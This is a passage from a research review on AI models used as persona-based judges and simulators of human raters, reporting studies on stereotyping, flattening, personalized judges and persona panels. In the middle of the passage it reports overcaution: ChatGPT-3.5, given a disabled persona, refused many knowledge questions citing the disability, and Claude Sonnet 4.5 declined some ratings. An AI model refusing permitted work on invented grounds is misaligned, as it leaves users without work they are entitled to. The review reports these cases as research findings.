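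If a developer can't recruit members of a group, asking other people to predict the group's views may not be better than asking a model. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), people made larger errors when predicting the judgments of the other gender, especially when women predicted men's, while GPT-OSS-120B's error stayed fairly stable.

Flattening was more widespread than misportrayal. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that all four models gave less varied answers than people on every question, by nearly every measure. When they sorted the answers into five categories, 100 responses from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

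Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, looked for similar uniformity in ratings. They gave Llama2-13B personas based on the real raters of two data sets and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On tweets about Brexit, alpha was 0.35 for the six human raters, while for their personas it was 0.81 at the lowest temperature and 0.58 at the highest. On abusive conversations with chatbots, it was 0.65 for the humans, and 0.91 at the lowest temperature and 0.60 at the highest for the personas.

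At the highest temperature, the personas therefore disagreed about the conversations slightly more than people did, but much of that disagreement was probably noise. A text classifier trained to predict the personas' labels had an F1 score of 64.6 at that temperature, compared with 85.7 at a low one.

Individual personas were also poor matches for the people they described. On the conversations, seven of the eight human raters were closest to the same persona, a white British woman called Olivia. The eighth was closest to the persona of another white British woman, and none of the other six personas was the best match for any rater. On the tweets, the persona of a male Muslim migrant best matched two raters from the Western comparison group.

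Part of this comes from the prompts. Several of the chatbot personas had almost identical descriptions, so we would expect them to agree. The Brexit prompt was about hate toward Brexit, but the human raters had labeled hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration. The results may therefore overstate how badly personas imitate individuals, even for a model this old.

### Which causes have direct evidence?

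The evidence that outsiders' writing causes misportrayal is indirect. Answers that resemble outsiders' imitations fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't trace them to particular training texts or change the training data. The best support comes from a test with names. Authors' names appear beside their writing more often than their race does, so a name may lead a model to draw on text written by members of the group. When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants. Names helped less for White personas.

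Their explanation for flattening is less convincing. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when a model reproduces the real split of answers, so it doesn't reward the model for always choosing the most likely one. If 70% of a group answers yes, a model that gives yes a 70% probability has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 99% has a loss of 1.39.

Instruction tuning is a more likely cause. The tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested spread their probability much less evenly than the base versions did. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found an extreme case in Llama-3.3-70B, which put more than 99.9% of its probability on one survey answer 88% of the time. The model often identified the answer most of a group preferred, but it couldn't reproduce the minority views. This concentration explains a lack of variety better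 than it explains exaggerated gaps between groups. A base model's wider spread may also reflect vagueness rather than knowledge of how people disagree.

Another possible cause is that the prompt makes identity seem relevant to every question. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) asked GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision to describe abstract art and ink blots after prompts such as "You are a Republican", and also to predict what members of each group would see. A language model then tried to identify the group from the descriptions.

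For GPT-4o mini's political descriptions, the classifier was right 50.5% of the time under the "You are" prompt, which is about chance, and 90.4% of the time when the model predicted a group's view. For people, it was right 49.3% of the time when they described what they saw and 65.0% when they predicted. People exaggerated too, but the model's shift was larger, from almost no group difference to an extreme one. The classifier may have recognized stereotypes more easily than real differences, so these percentages don't measure exaggeration alone. The "You are" prompt also did not always remove group differences, since the classifier could still tell introverts from extroverts 77.3% of the time.

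An instruction to stay in character can have a similar effect. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas and tested them on 24 sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. One of their instructions said that responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". ChatGPT-3.5 had a 33% lower relative score with a physically disabled persona than with an able-bodied one. In 58% of its errors with the disabled persona, it refused to answer, often citing the disability. Yet when asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, the same model answered that it does not.

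These deficits are clearly invented, because disability is no reason to get history or chemistry questions wrong. With ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the personas showed a significant drop on at least one data set, compared with 42% with GPT-4-Turbo. Telling ChatGPT-3.5 not to make stereotypical assumptions had little or no effect. The main results average over three persona instructions, so they don't show how much of the drop came from the one about abilities.

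*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that a persona can strongly change what a model writes. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, ChatGPT's statements about groups and other topics averaged 0.11 without a persona, 0.06 as "a good person" and 0.64 as "a terrible person". Most of the study's 90 personas were historical figures, and the prompts usually asked for something bad about the topic. The results do not show whether a demographic persona distorts a judge's verdicts.

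### Names, labels and interviews

Early work found that both the demographic profile and the wording of the instruction could change a model's predictions substantially. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 models from six families, including InstructGPT and Flan-T5, on seven data sets covering toxicity, hate speech, stance and sentiment. Adding demographic profiles changed more than 80% of predictions in the most extreme case. Paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the profile changed up to 35%.

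Profiles sometimes improved accuracy, though apparently not because they described the actual raters. On one toxicity data set, InstructGPT's accuracy rose from 76% to 79% with profiles of raters from a different data set. Beck and colleagues also compared a majority vote over several profiles with a single answer produced without a profile, so some of the gain may have come from voting.

Lutz and colleagues varied how a persona prompt assigns the role and how it signals the demographic group. The prompt assigned the role with "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", or an interview in which the persona had already answered questions about identity. It signaled the group with an ordinary label, a category label such as "gender 'female'", or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". Five instruction-tuned models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations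 of race and gender.

The researchers counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often for a group than for a reference group (White people for race, men for gender). For Black women, these included "resilience" and "strength". The table shows how much each wording change altered the number of marked words, with the other features held constant.

| Model | Name instead of ordinary label | Category label instead of ordinary label | Interview instead of "You are" |
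|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −18.9 | −5.1 | −15.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −14.2 | −6.3 | −11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.2 | −2.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −5.6 | −4.3 | −3.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −4.5 | −2.9 | −3.5 |

These reductions are large. When Llama-3.3-70B describes itself as a Hispanic man, the researchers' statistical model implies about 32 marked words with "You are" and an ordinary label, 21 with an interview and 18 with a name. "Think of" had no consistent advantage over "You are". The interview also nearly eliminated one stereotype. When prompted in English with "Think of" and an ordinary label, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in another language, but with an interview it wrote none that way.

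A name may reduce stereotyping partly because the model doesn't recognize the intended group. Some surnames chosen to suggest Black Americans led models to describe people living in France. The interview format made some models drop the persona more often. Under some combinations, particularly interviews with non-binary personas, Gemma-3-27B refused or answered as an AI assistant every time. The researchers removed those responses before counting marked words, so Gemma's improvement applies only to the remaining answers.

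Less stereotyped writing also doesn't guarantee more faithful answers. On 100 opinion questions, the interview format brought four of the five models significantly closer to the groups' real answers. For OLMo-2-7B, which matched those answers best, the interview reduced the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12 with an ordinary or category label but left it at 0.14 with a name. Random answers scored 0.25. An interview with an ordinary label is therefore a sensible format to try on a judge, but this study didn't test ratings of texts.

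### Prompts for judging toxicity

*Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi, 2026) did test ratings. Eight open-weight judges from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, half of them trained further to reason, decided whether social media posts were offensive. Their verdicts were compared with labels from eight groups defined by race and gender, for 64 judge-group pairs.

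They compared three methods with a prompt without a persona. The simplest was an instruction to imagine being, say, an Asian man and how he would feel about the post. The second was a "value profile", a description of a group's values that another model had inferred from 14 labeled examples. The third was a persona prompt that GPT-4o had repeatedly revised to raise accuracy on the group's labels. The table shows the number of pairs in which each method was significantly better or worse than the prompt without a persona.

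| Method | Better | Worse | No significant difference | Labels from the group used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple persona | 34 | 7 | 23 | none |
| Value profile | 42 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Revised persona | 43 | 5 | 16 | 200 |
| Classifier combining all four prompts | 58 | 0 | 6 | 30% of the data, plus those above |

No prompt was best throughout. The value profile significantly beat the revised persona in 18 pairs and lost to it in 19. The simple persona helped ordinary models in 23 of 32 pairs, compared with 11 for reasoning models, and five of its seven losses came from one small reasoning model.

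These results look better for personas than those of Occhipinti and colleagues, but the comparison was less well controlled. The prompt without a persona called the judge an expert in linguistic analysis and defined offensiveness to include whether a post could offend anyone, which could lead it to flag many posts. The persona prompt kept the definition but asked how one person would feel, and that question alone could make the judge more lenient.

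The results for Hispanic women fit this explanation. Hispanic women labeled 65% of their posts offensive, the highest share of any group, and persona prompts made the judges call posts harmless more often. The simple persona helped one judge match their labels and hurt two, and the value profile hurt six. Asian men labeled 37% of their posts offensive, and the simple persona helped seven of the eight judges match them. The share of posts a group labeled offensive can't be the whole explanation, because the simple persona also helped seven judges match White men, who labeled 57% offensive. The groups didn't all rate the same posts, so these shares don't show which group is more easily offended.

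Atil and colleagues propose combining the prompts. For each judge and group, they train a small classifier, a support vector machine, to predict the group's label for a post from the four yes-or-no verdicts. Four verdicts can form only 16 patterns, so the classifier works much like a lookup table. It might learn that Asian women usually find a post harmless when the judge flags it only under the prompt without a persona.

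This helps some judges more than others. When Qwen2.5-32B judged posts for Asian men, its F1 score was 0.66 without a persona, 0.77 with the simple persona and 0.78 with the classifier. The corresponding scores for the small reasoning version of Llama were 0.61, 0.58 and 0.71.

To correct a judge's stereotypes, the classifier needs labels from real members of each group, which the persona was supposed to replace. The four prompts together beat the best sets of two or three, which suggests that each adds some information. But the study didn't test a judge without a persona that had a separate cutoff for each group, so it doesn't show whether the personas are worth the extra prompts.

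## Can a richer profile reproduce one person's judgments?

A demographic persona reveals little about any one member of a group, so an obvious next step is to tell the model more about the person, such as their opinions, habits and values, or how they rated other texts. Longer descriptions have helped only modestly. A person's past judgments help more, but models given them still get many of that person's other judgments wrong, and someone has to collect the past judgments first.

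### How much a profile could explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in human ratings a profile could explain, regardless of which model reads it. The profiles contained demographics and, in some data sets, attitudes and behavior such as media habits. They used R², the share of variance explained, which is also the proportion by which the profile reduces the squared error of the best guesses.

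Suppose four women rate a comment 2, 3, 4 and 5, and four men rate it 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we don't know the raters' gender, the best guess for each rating is 3, and the squared errors add up to 12. If we do, the best guesses are 3.5 for women and 2.5 for men, and the squared errors add up to 10. R² is 1 − 10/12, or about 17%. Although the two groups' averages differ by one point, knowing gender doesn't reduce the average miss, which is one point in both cases.

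The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a description of its members. In this example, women on average find the comment more offensive than men do, but the woman gives the higher rating in only 10 of the 16 possible pairs of one woman and one man.

In the ten rating data sets that Hu and Collier examined, profiles explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the total variation in ratings (R²), including 2.9% for the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings and 1.4% for politeness. The total includes differences between texts, which a judge can detect without a profile. The published figures imply that profiles explain between 1% and 15% of the disagreement about the same text, and about 4% for offensiveness. By contrast, profiles explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

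These numbers are not a strict upper limit, because the regression ignored combinations of traits, which matter somewhat. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. The study also collected 10 demographic facts and 21 psychological measures about each person, including measures of moral values and empathy. These traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, and including interactions between them raised this to 6.9%.

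Language models can use a profile when it is informative. Hu and Collier gave models profiles of real survey respondents and asked them to predict the respondents' answers to election-survey questions. Tulu-2-DPO-70B captured about 81% of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variation, the models' predictions often explained almost none, and most rating tasks fall in that range.

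Across four rating tasks, adding a profile raised GPT-4's R² on irony detection and lowered it on the other three. The biggest improvement was for Llama-2-70B on toxicity, where R² rose from 0.17 to 0.40. Since profiles explained only 3% of the variation in that sample, the added text probably corrected a general fault in the model's ratings.

### Guessing which answer a person would prefer

In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, judges given a person's profile often chose a different response than that person did. The table shows how often judge and person agreed. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

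| Data set | GPT-4 | Command R+ | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 94.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 79.6% |
| PRISM (chatbot replies) | 72.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| OpinionQA (survey answers) | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| Empathic Conversations (reactions to news) | 59.1% | 54.1% | 50.7% | 52.9% |

GPT-4's average of 72.5% overstates how well it predicts preferences. In the Reddit data, one of the two responses openly reflects something in the profile, so the task is closer to reading comprehension. Without that data set, GPT-4 averaged 65%.

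The researchers attribute much of the error to profiles that contain nothing relevant to the question. For example, it is hard to infer what someone likes to drink from the fact that they are a doctor. So the researchers asked the judges to rate their certainty from 1 to 100, with 80 as the threshold for high certainty. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right in about 90% of its high-certainty cases and 70% of the rest, but only 12% of cases were high-certainty. On OpinionQA, it was right in about 80% of its high-certainty cases and 60% of the rest, and 16% of cases were high-certainty.

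The same threshold was much less useful with other models. Command R+ reported high certainty on only 2 of 3,015 OpinionQA cases. Llama 3 reported high certainty on three-quarters of the PRISM cases and was right in 75% of those. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on OpinionQA when it reported high certainty. Anyone using stated certainty to filter verdicts would need to set the threshold separately for each judge, using real answers from the people that judge is supposed to represent.

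A judge might also report high certainty because almost everyone would prefer the same response, in which case it doesn't need the profile. This is probably not the whole explanation, because when GPT-4 received only one attribute on PRISM, such as location or education, it never reported high certainty, and its accuracy was about 60%.

People given the same profiles did about as well as GPT-4. Dong and colleagues had three people guess the answer in each of 300 OpinionQA cases and took the majority vote. The vote was right in 63.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 62.3%, a difference of three cases. When highly certain, GPT-4 was right in 38 of 48 cases and people in 30 of 42, but these samples are too small to show that GPT-4 was better. The near tie suggests that the main limit was the information in the profile. It also means that having strangers check a personalized judge is a poor substitute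 for asking the person concerned.

More context is not always enough for a judge to reproduce a person's judgments. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four judges on whether real users would like or dislike parts of a personalized research tool's output. The judges saw the same context as the users, including relevant papers and highlighted passages, plus six worked examples. But they predicted satisfaction no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

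### Past judgments and the reasons for them

A person's earlier decisions are more directly relevant to predicting their judgments than a description of the person. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 trained raters, who made 4,200 choices between pairs of chatbot replies. Half the choices were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and raters could answer "neutral". Software recorded their clicks and how long they looked at each part of the screen. Afterward, the raters watched a replay and explained their reasons aloud.

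The judge saw between one and eight of a rater's earlier decisions and predicted that rater's choice on a new pair of replies. It decided whether the rater would have a preference and, if so, which one the rater would prefer. The table shows average accuracy across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier. Random guessing would give 33%.

| What the judge saw about the rater | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
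|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past judgments and click records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments, reasons and click records | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Reasons helped, but click records canceled much of the benefit. The largest gain was 9.9 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons on harmlessness (48.2% to 58.1%), but it was the best of 64 combinations of model, information and number of examples, so luck probably inflated it. The same setup gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. The average gains from judgments with reasons, 5.3 and 4.1 points, are a safer guide for developers.

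Any worked examples might help a judge understand the task, so He and colleagues also tried examples from other raters. In the cases where they could compare the two, a rater's own examples outperformed other people's by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so at least part of the benefit is specific to the rater.

PersonaJudge may not capture the person very deeply, though. It did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts the rater's most frequent answer (it was 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 better on helpfulness). If a rater usually answers "neutral", that tendency may be much of what the judge learns from the examples.

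A more demanding test is whether the judge can predict a rater who disagrees with the majority. Raters did so in 20% to 23% of cases, and PersonaJudge gave the rater's exact answer in about 36% of those, compared with 33% for random guessing. He et al. stress a different comparison, with a judge that always matches the majority, which would score zero on these cases.

The raters who most often departed from the majority were also the hardest to predict overall. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a much larger study, which tested 15 algorithms trained on ratings, rather than prompted judges, on 46 data sets. Within a data set, predictions for a rater whose disagreement with others was one standard deviation above average had a mean squared error that was higher by 2.5% of the squared range of the scale, or 0.4 on a five-point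 scale.

These methods are worst at predicting the judgments of people who disagree with other raters, who are also the people with the most to gain from a personalized judge. Someone who agrees with everyone else hardly needs one, because an ordinary judge that predicts the average rater's judgment will do.

### Turning past judgments into a value profile

Atil and colleagues used value profiles of whole groups, but a model can also write a profile of a single person from that person's past ratings.

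In the PluriHarms study, Li and colleagues used 100 of each person's ratings to predict the other 50. With no information about the rater, GPT-4.1's predictions were off by an average of 26.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a value profile reduced the average error to 23.3 points, and adding the person's 100 ratings as examples reduced it to 19.6. When the examples showed average ratings instead of the person's own, the error was 25.4 points, so most of the improvement from the examples came from information about the individual.

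A newer model did not do noticeably better. With the same 100 examples, GPT-5 missed by 19.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to give a rating in 11% of cases.

As with group personas, some of the gain may come from correcting ratings that are generally too high or too low for the person. The main comparison has no baseline that makes only this correction, so it doesn't show how well the judge learned which requests a person finds unusually harmful.

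Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared ratings, value profiles and demographics more directly. They trained Gemma 2 9B separately with each kind of information and tested it on people whose ratings it had not seen in training. Their measure of usefulness is the drop in prediction loss:

usable information = loss without information about the rater − loss with it

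For example, if past ratings reduce the loss from 0.90 to 0.80 and a value profile reduces it to 0.83, the profile has preserved 70% of the usable information. On all four large data sets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70%. Past ratings were the most informative, followed by value profiles and then demographics, except on a survey of political opinions, where demographics (which included political affiliation) were more informative than value profiles.

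Profiles preserved less in PluriHarms, where GPT-4.1 improved only about 45% as much with a value profile as with the ratings. The two measures differ, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable. Some of the gap may be because Sorensen and colleagues trained the model that read the profiles, while GPT-4.1 only received them in a prompt.

Their results also suggest why demographics do so badly. The researchers sorted people who had rated the safety of chatbot conversations into just two value profiles, one for people with a high tolerance for offensive language and one for people sensitive to potential harm. These profiles preserved 60% of the usable information. When the researchers used four profiles, each contained people from every demographic group in similar proportions. So the raters differed in real, simple ways that a demographic persona could not have identified.

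### Does fine-tuning teach demographics or individuals?

Prompted judges may do poorly with demographics because they haven't been trained on how demographics relate to ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, or training it further, on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary rater ID, or both.

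When the model predicted how raters from its training data would judge new texts, demographics improved its predictions. An ID number for each rater improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID number made little further difference. The ID number only lets the model connect a rater with the ratings that person gave in training, and contains no information about what kind of person the rater is.

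Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics helped mainly with raters whose combination of attributes was unique, because such a combination works like an ID number. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but many other combinations belonged to only one person. For raters with common combinations, demographics gave no consistent or substantial gain.

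The researchers acknowledge that people with rare demographic combinations might also have had distinctive experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. But if the model had learned a general link between demographics and ratings, demographics should also have improved its predictions for new people. When the researchers tested it on raters who were absent from training, adding demographics or ID numbers to the text improved predictions negligibly, if at all.

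Raters' ID numbers, which let the model learn individuals' habits, also brought its predicted label distributions closer to the real ones for texts that divided raters. This is a promising way to avoid flattening differences between raters, but it works only for people whose ratings are in the training data.

Orlikowski and colleagues cite a conflicting earlier study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse than using the text alone. Their own main experiments used one fairly small model and American raters, although a smaller test with Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

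### Which information helps most, and what it costs

No study has compared every kind of information, but the comparisons that overlap support this order, from most to least useful:

1. past judgments with the person's reasons
2. past judgments alone
3. a value profile written from past judgments
4. demographics, except for political opinions, where they can beat a value profile

Adding click records made predictions worse. Past judgments can also be used to fine-tune a model on an individual rater, but none of these studies compared this directly with putting the same judgments in a prompt.

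The three most useful kinds of information all require ratings from the person being imitated. In PluriHarms, each person had to rate 100 requests before the judge could predict 50 more. This saves work only if the judge then rates many more items. Fewer ratings may be enough for a small gain, because PersonaJudge's accuracy hardly improved beyond four examples. Reasons take about five times as long per item to collect as click records. He and colleagues suggest collecting reasons only where accuracy about individuals matters most, such as in safety or fairness audits.

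A profile can compromise a rater's privacy even when the data seem harmless. Age, gender, race and education were enough to single out many of the raters in the fine-tuning study. A value profile can also expose beliefs that a person never chose to share, and it may attribute beliefs they don't hold, since different values can lead to the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or correct their own profiles, which is easier with a paragraph of text than with a list of ratings. Dong and colleagues argue that personalization should be opt-in.

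Algorithms may predict people who share only a few ratings about as well as people who share many. Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant link between how many ratings a person had contributed and how well the algorithms predicted that person. But they didn't remove anyone's ratings, so this is weak evidence that withholding data doesn't reduce accuracy.

People also change their minds, so a judge built from old ratings may reproduce opinions its subject no longer holds. Even over a short period, people don't always repeat their judgments. Suppose Ruth chooses between pairs of replies and, when asked again a week later, makes the same choice 80% of the time. If she is equally inconsistent on every pair, even a judge that always picked her more likely choice would match her only about 89% of the time. He and colleagues did not ask their raters to judge anything twice, so we don't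 know how much of PersonaJudge's error a better judge could remove.

A personalized judge that works on one task may also fail on another. Ten of the PersonaJudge raters judged both helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters who often answered "neutral" on one task tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73), but the judge's accuracy in predicting a rater on one task was only weakly related to its accuracy on the other (0.18). Both figures are rough because they come from only ten people. Still, a developer who has checked a judge against Ruth's views on helpfulness would need to check it again before using it to predict what she considers harmful.

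## Does a panel of different personas judge like a varied group of people?

When several people mark the same essay, one may be too harsh about spelling and another too impressed by confident prose. Averaging their marks helps because these errors differ and partly cancel out. Some developers hope to get the same benefit from one language model by giving it several personas and having them vote or debate. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a November survey of evaluation with AI agents, describes collaboration between agents as a way to reduce a single evaluator's bias.

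The evidence so far mostly suggests that a panel of personas does not judge like a varied group of people. Personas run on the same model seem to share most of its errors, and a persona with a strong slant can shift the panel's judgments toward its own. Persona panels look more promising for finding faults than for scoring.

### Early gains from persona panels

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test. Judges compared two replies to each of 80 open-ended questions, one from ChatGPT and one from the open model Vicuna-13B, and chose the better one. Each panel consisted of two copies of the same model with different roles, which took turns commenting for two rounds. A single ChatGPT judge matched the majority vote of three raters on 53.8% of questions, and a ChatGPT panel matched it on 60.0%. With GPT-4, using a panel raised agreement from 61.3% to 63.8%.

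These gains amount to five questions for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4. Even if the ChatGPT panel had corrected five verdicts and introduced no errors, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.06, so the improvement could be due to chance. When both copies had the same role, agreement was 53.8%, no better than a single judge. Chan and colleagues conclude that different roles are essential, but that conclusion rests on the same five questions. When three personas spoke simultaneously instead of in turn, the panel beat the single judge by only one question.

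On a second task, rating replies in conversations, the GPT-4 panel's average rank correlation with raters rose from 0.658 to 0.684. The correlation rose for naturalness, coherence and engagement but fell from 0.774 to 0.722 for whether replies were grounded in the facts provided.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent-as-Judge*, point out that hand-written personas are arbitrary, because one researcher's "teacher" may care about grammar and another's about keeping children interested. Their system, MAJ-Eval, builds personas from research papers instead. It lists the groups a paper describes, such as parents or clinicians, and writes a persona for each concern a group has. Personas from the same group debate, and the system averages the groups' final ratings. On 70 questions and answers about children's stories and 102 summaries of medical research, the researchers report that MAJ-Eval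 matched expert ratings better than a single judge or ChatEval did.

It is hard to tell how much the personas contributed. One of the concerns MAJ-Eval lists for parents is that questions should encourage creativity rather than factual recall. A developer could add that to a single judge's rubric. *LLM Agents at the Roundtable* (2025) uses personas in a similar way to mark essays. One is a teacher who checks structure and grammar, and others cover content and whether the essay answers the question. The personas divide the criteria among themselves, and giving the teacher a name and ten years of experience may add nothing. A single judge with the full list of criteria would be a tougher baseline.

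### A strict marker and a lenient one

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, separated the effect of the roles from that of the debate. They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (9 and 27 billion) to score 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5 on criteria such as organization and coherence. The targets were the average scores of two raters for each essay and three for each summary.

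In the main condition, one model played both a strict marker and a lenient one. For essays, the strict marker had to assume the text had flaws and could give a 4 or 5 only for clearly visible strengths. The lenient marker gave at least a 3 unless there was an obvious flaw. Both scored the text independently, then went through four rounds of reading each other's scores and reasons and revising their own. The final score was the average of the two.

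The table shows results averaged over the six models. Error is the root mean squared error, in points on the scale, and order is the rank correlation with raters. The lenient marker's mean scores are calculated using its published difference from the raters' mean.

| Condition | Essays: error | Essays: order | Essays: mean score | Summaries: error | Summaries: order | Summaries: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
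| Human raters | | | 3.486 | | | 4.285 |
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.345 | 0.682 | 0.458 | 3.935 |
| Strict marker alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.733 | 0.884 | 0.447 | 3.672 |
| Lenient marker alone | 0.582 | 0.478 | 3.572 | 0.498 | 0.417 | 4.228 |
| Two neutral judges debate | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.249 | 0.687 | 0.447 | 3.964 |
| Strict and lenient debate | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.900 | 0.813 | 0.409 | 3.831 |
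| Strict and lenient debate, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.767 | 0.994 | 0.368 | 3.667 |

The debate between the strict and lenient markers raised the error on essays by 0.291. The same rounds of debate between two neutral judges raised it by only 0.089, and hardly changed the error on summaries. The strict marker's error on essays rose by 0.329 without any debate, so the strict instruction was enough to cause the increase.

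The strict marker's extra error comes mostly from scoring essays uniformly low, about 0.75 points below the raters. It ranked the essays almost as well as the single judge did. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that correcting each judge's mean score would leave both with an error of about 0.6. Like many expert personas, the strict role seems mainly to have changed the judge's threshold.

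On essays, two neutral judges who debated ranked the texts less accurately than a single judge (0.451, compared with 0.504), so debate did harm even without the strict and lenient roles. The strict and lenient pair did worse still. The roles therefore account for how high the scores were, but much less for the errors in ranking.

The debate also pulled the two markers' scores toward the strict one's. On essays, the strict marker alone scored 0.754 points below the raters and the lenient one 0.086 above, so their midpoint was 0.334 below. After debating, they scored 0.589 below. Song and colleagues call this the dominance of the strict stance. With GPT-4o-mini, the pair's average fell from 3.08 before the debate to 2.45 after it, so averaging the two independent scores without a debate would have been more accurate.

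The strict marker's dominance may come partly from the prompts. The lenient marker's minimum score of 3 has little effect when raters already average 3.5 or 4.3, while the strict marker's presumption of flaws affects nearly every text. The instructions for revising essay scores also favored the strict marker, which was allowed to raise scores that were too harsh, while the lenient marker was told to lower scores that lacked evidence. The instructions for summaries were more even, and the final scores were closer to the midpoint (0.454 below the raters, compared with a midpoint of 0.335 below). A lenient marker with more forceful instructions might have had more influence on the final scores.

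Hiding the numerical scores made the results worse, which counts against the idea that the debaters went wrong by anchoring on each other's numbers.

The averages hide large differences between models. On essays, the debate between strict and lenient markers more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's error, from 0.518 to 1.207, but barely changed the error of Gemma 3 27B and 4B. The results for Gemma 3 12B contradict the main conclusion. Its error on essays was 0.643 alone, 0.922 in the debate with roles and 1.035 in the neutral debate, so debating raised its error even without roles. This model accounts for about three-quarters of the extra error that the neutral debate added on essays.

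Using two different models didn't solve the problem either. With Qwen3.5-9B as the strict marker and Gemma 3 27B as the lenient one, the error on essays was 1.143. Swapping their roles reduced it to 0.746. None of the four mixed pairs that Song and colleagues tried beat Gemma 3 27B judging alone, which had an error of 0.528.

The single judges scored the texts lower than the raters did on both tasks, so the lenient marker's higher scores reduced its error. But it ranked the texts slightly worse, and its low error here doesn't justify using lenient judges in general.

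### Debate and other biases

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether debate reduces biases unrelated to strictness. They had judges compare pairs of answers, then changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one, said that most people preferred one, or told the judge to work through the question first. They measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

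In the debate, a critic that had been encouraged to disagree commented on the judge's verdict. Consistency fell sharply after the first exchange and didn't recover in later ones. On one set of questions, consistency after a change of order fell from 79.3% to 66.7% when GPT-4o-mini played both parts, and from 82.1% to 71.5% when DeepSeek-V3 did. The same happened in tests of the other biases and with pairs of different models.

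These results don't show that the judges became less accurate, and some of the drop in consistency may be noise. Each debate adds several randomly generated steps, so two debates about the same answers could easily end differently. Rerunning the same debates would show how much consistency is lost this way. The critic was always supposed to disagree, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of the critic's role from the effect of discussion.

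Ma and colleagues got better results with a different arrangement, in which several models judged independently and a "meta-judge" then either picked one of their verdicts or wrote its own. The meta-judge's consistency was usually within two points of a single judge's, and sometimes higher.

It also helped to use a critic model whose internals had been modified so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency was 83.1%, compared with 79.3% when it judged alone. A persona couldn't remove the effect of order, because telling a model to be impartial doesn't change how it processes the order of its input.

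### How many votes is a panel worth?

Whether voting helps depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ. The average of k judges then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

If the errors are independent, φ is 0 and the variance is σ²/k. The panel is therefore worth as many independent judges as would produce the same variance:

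effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

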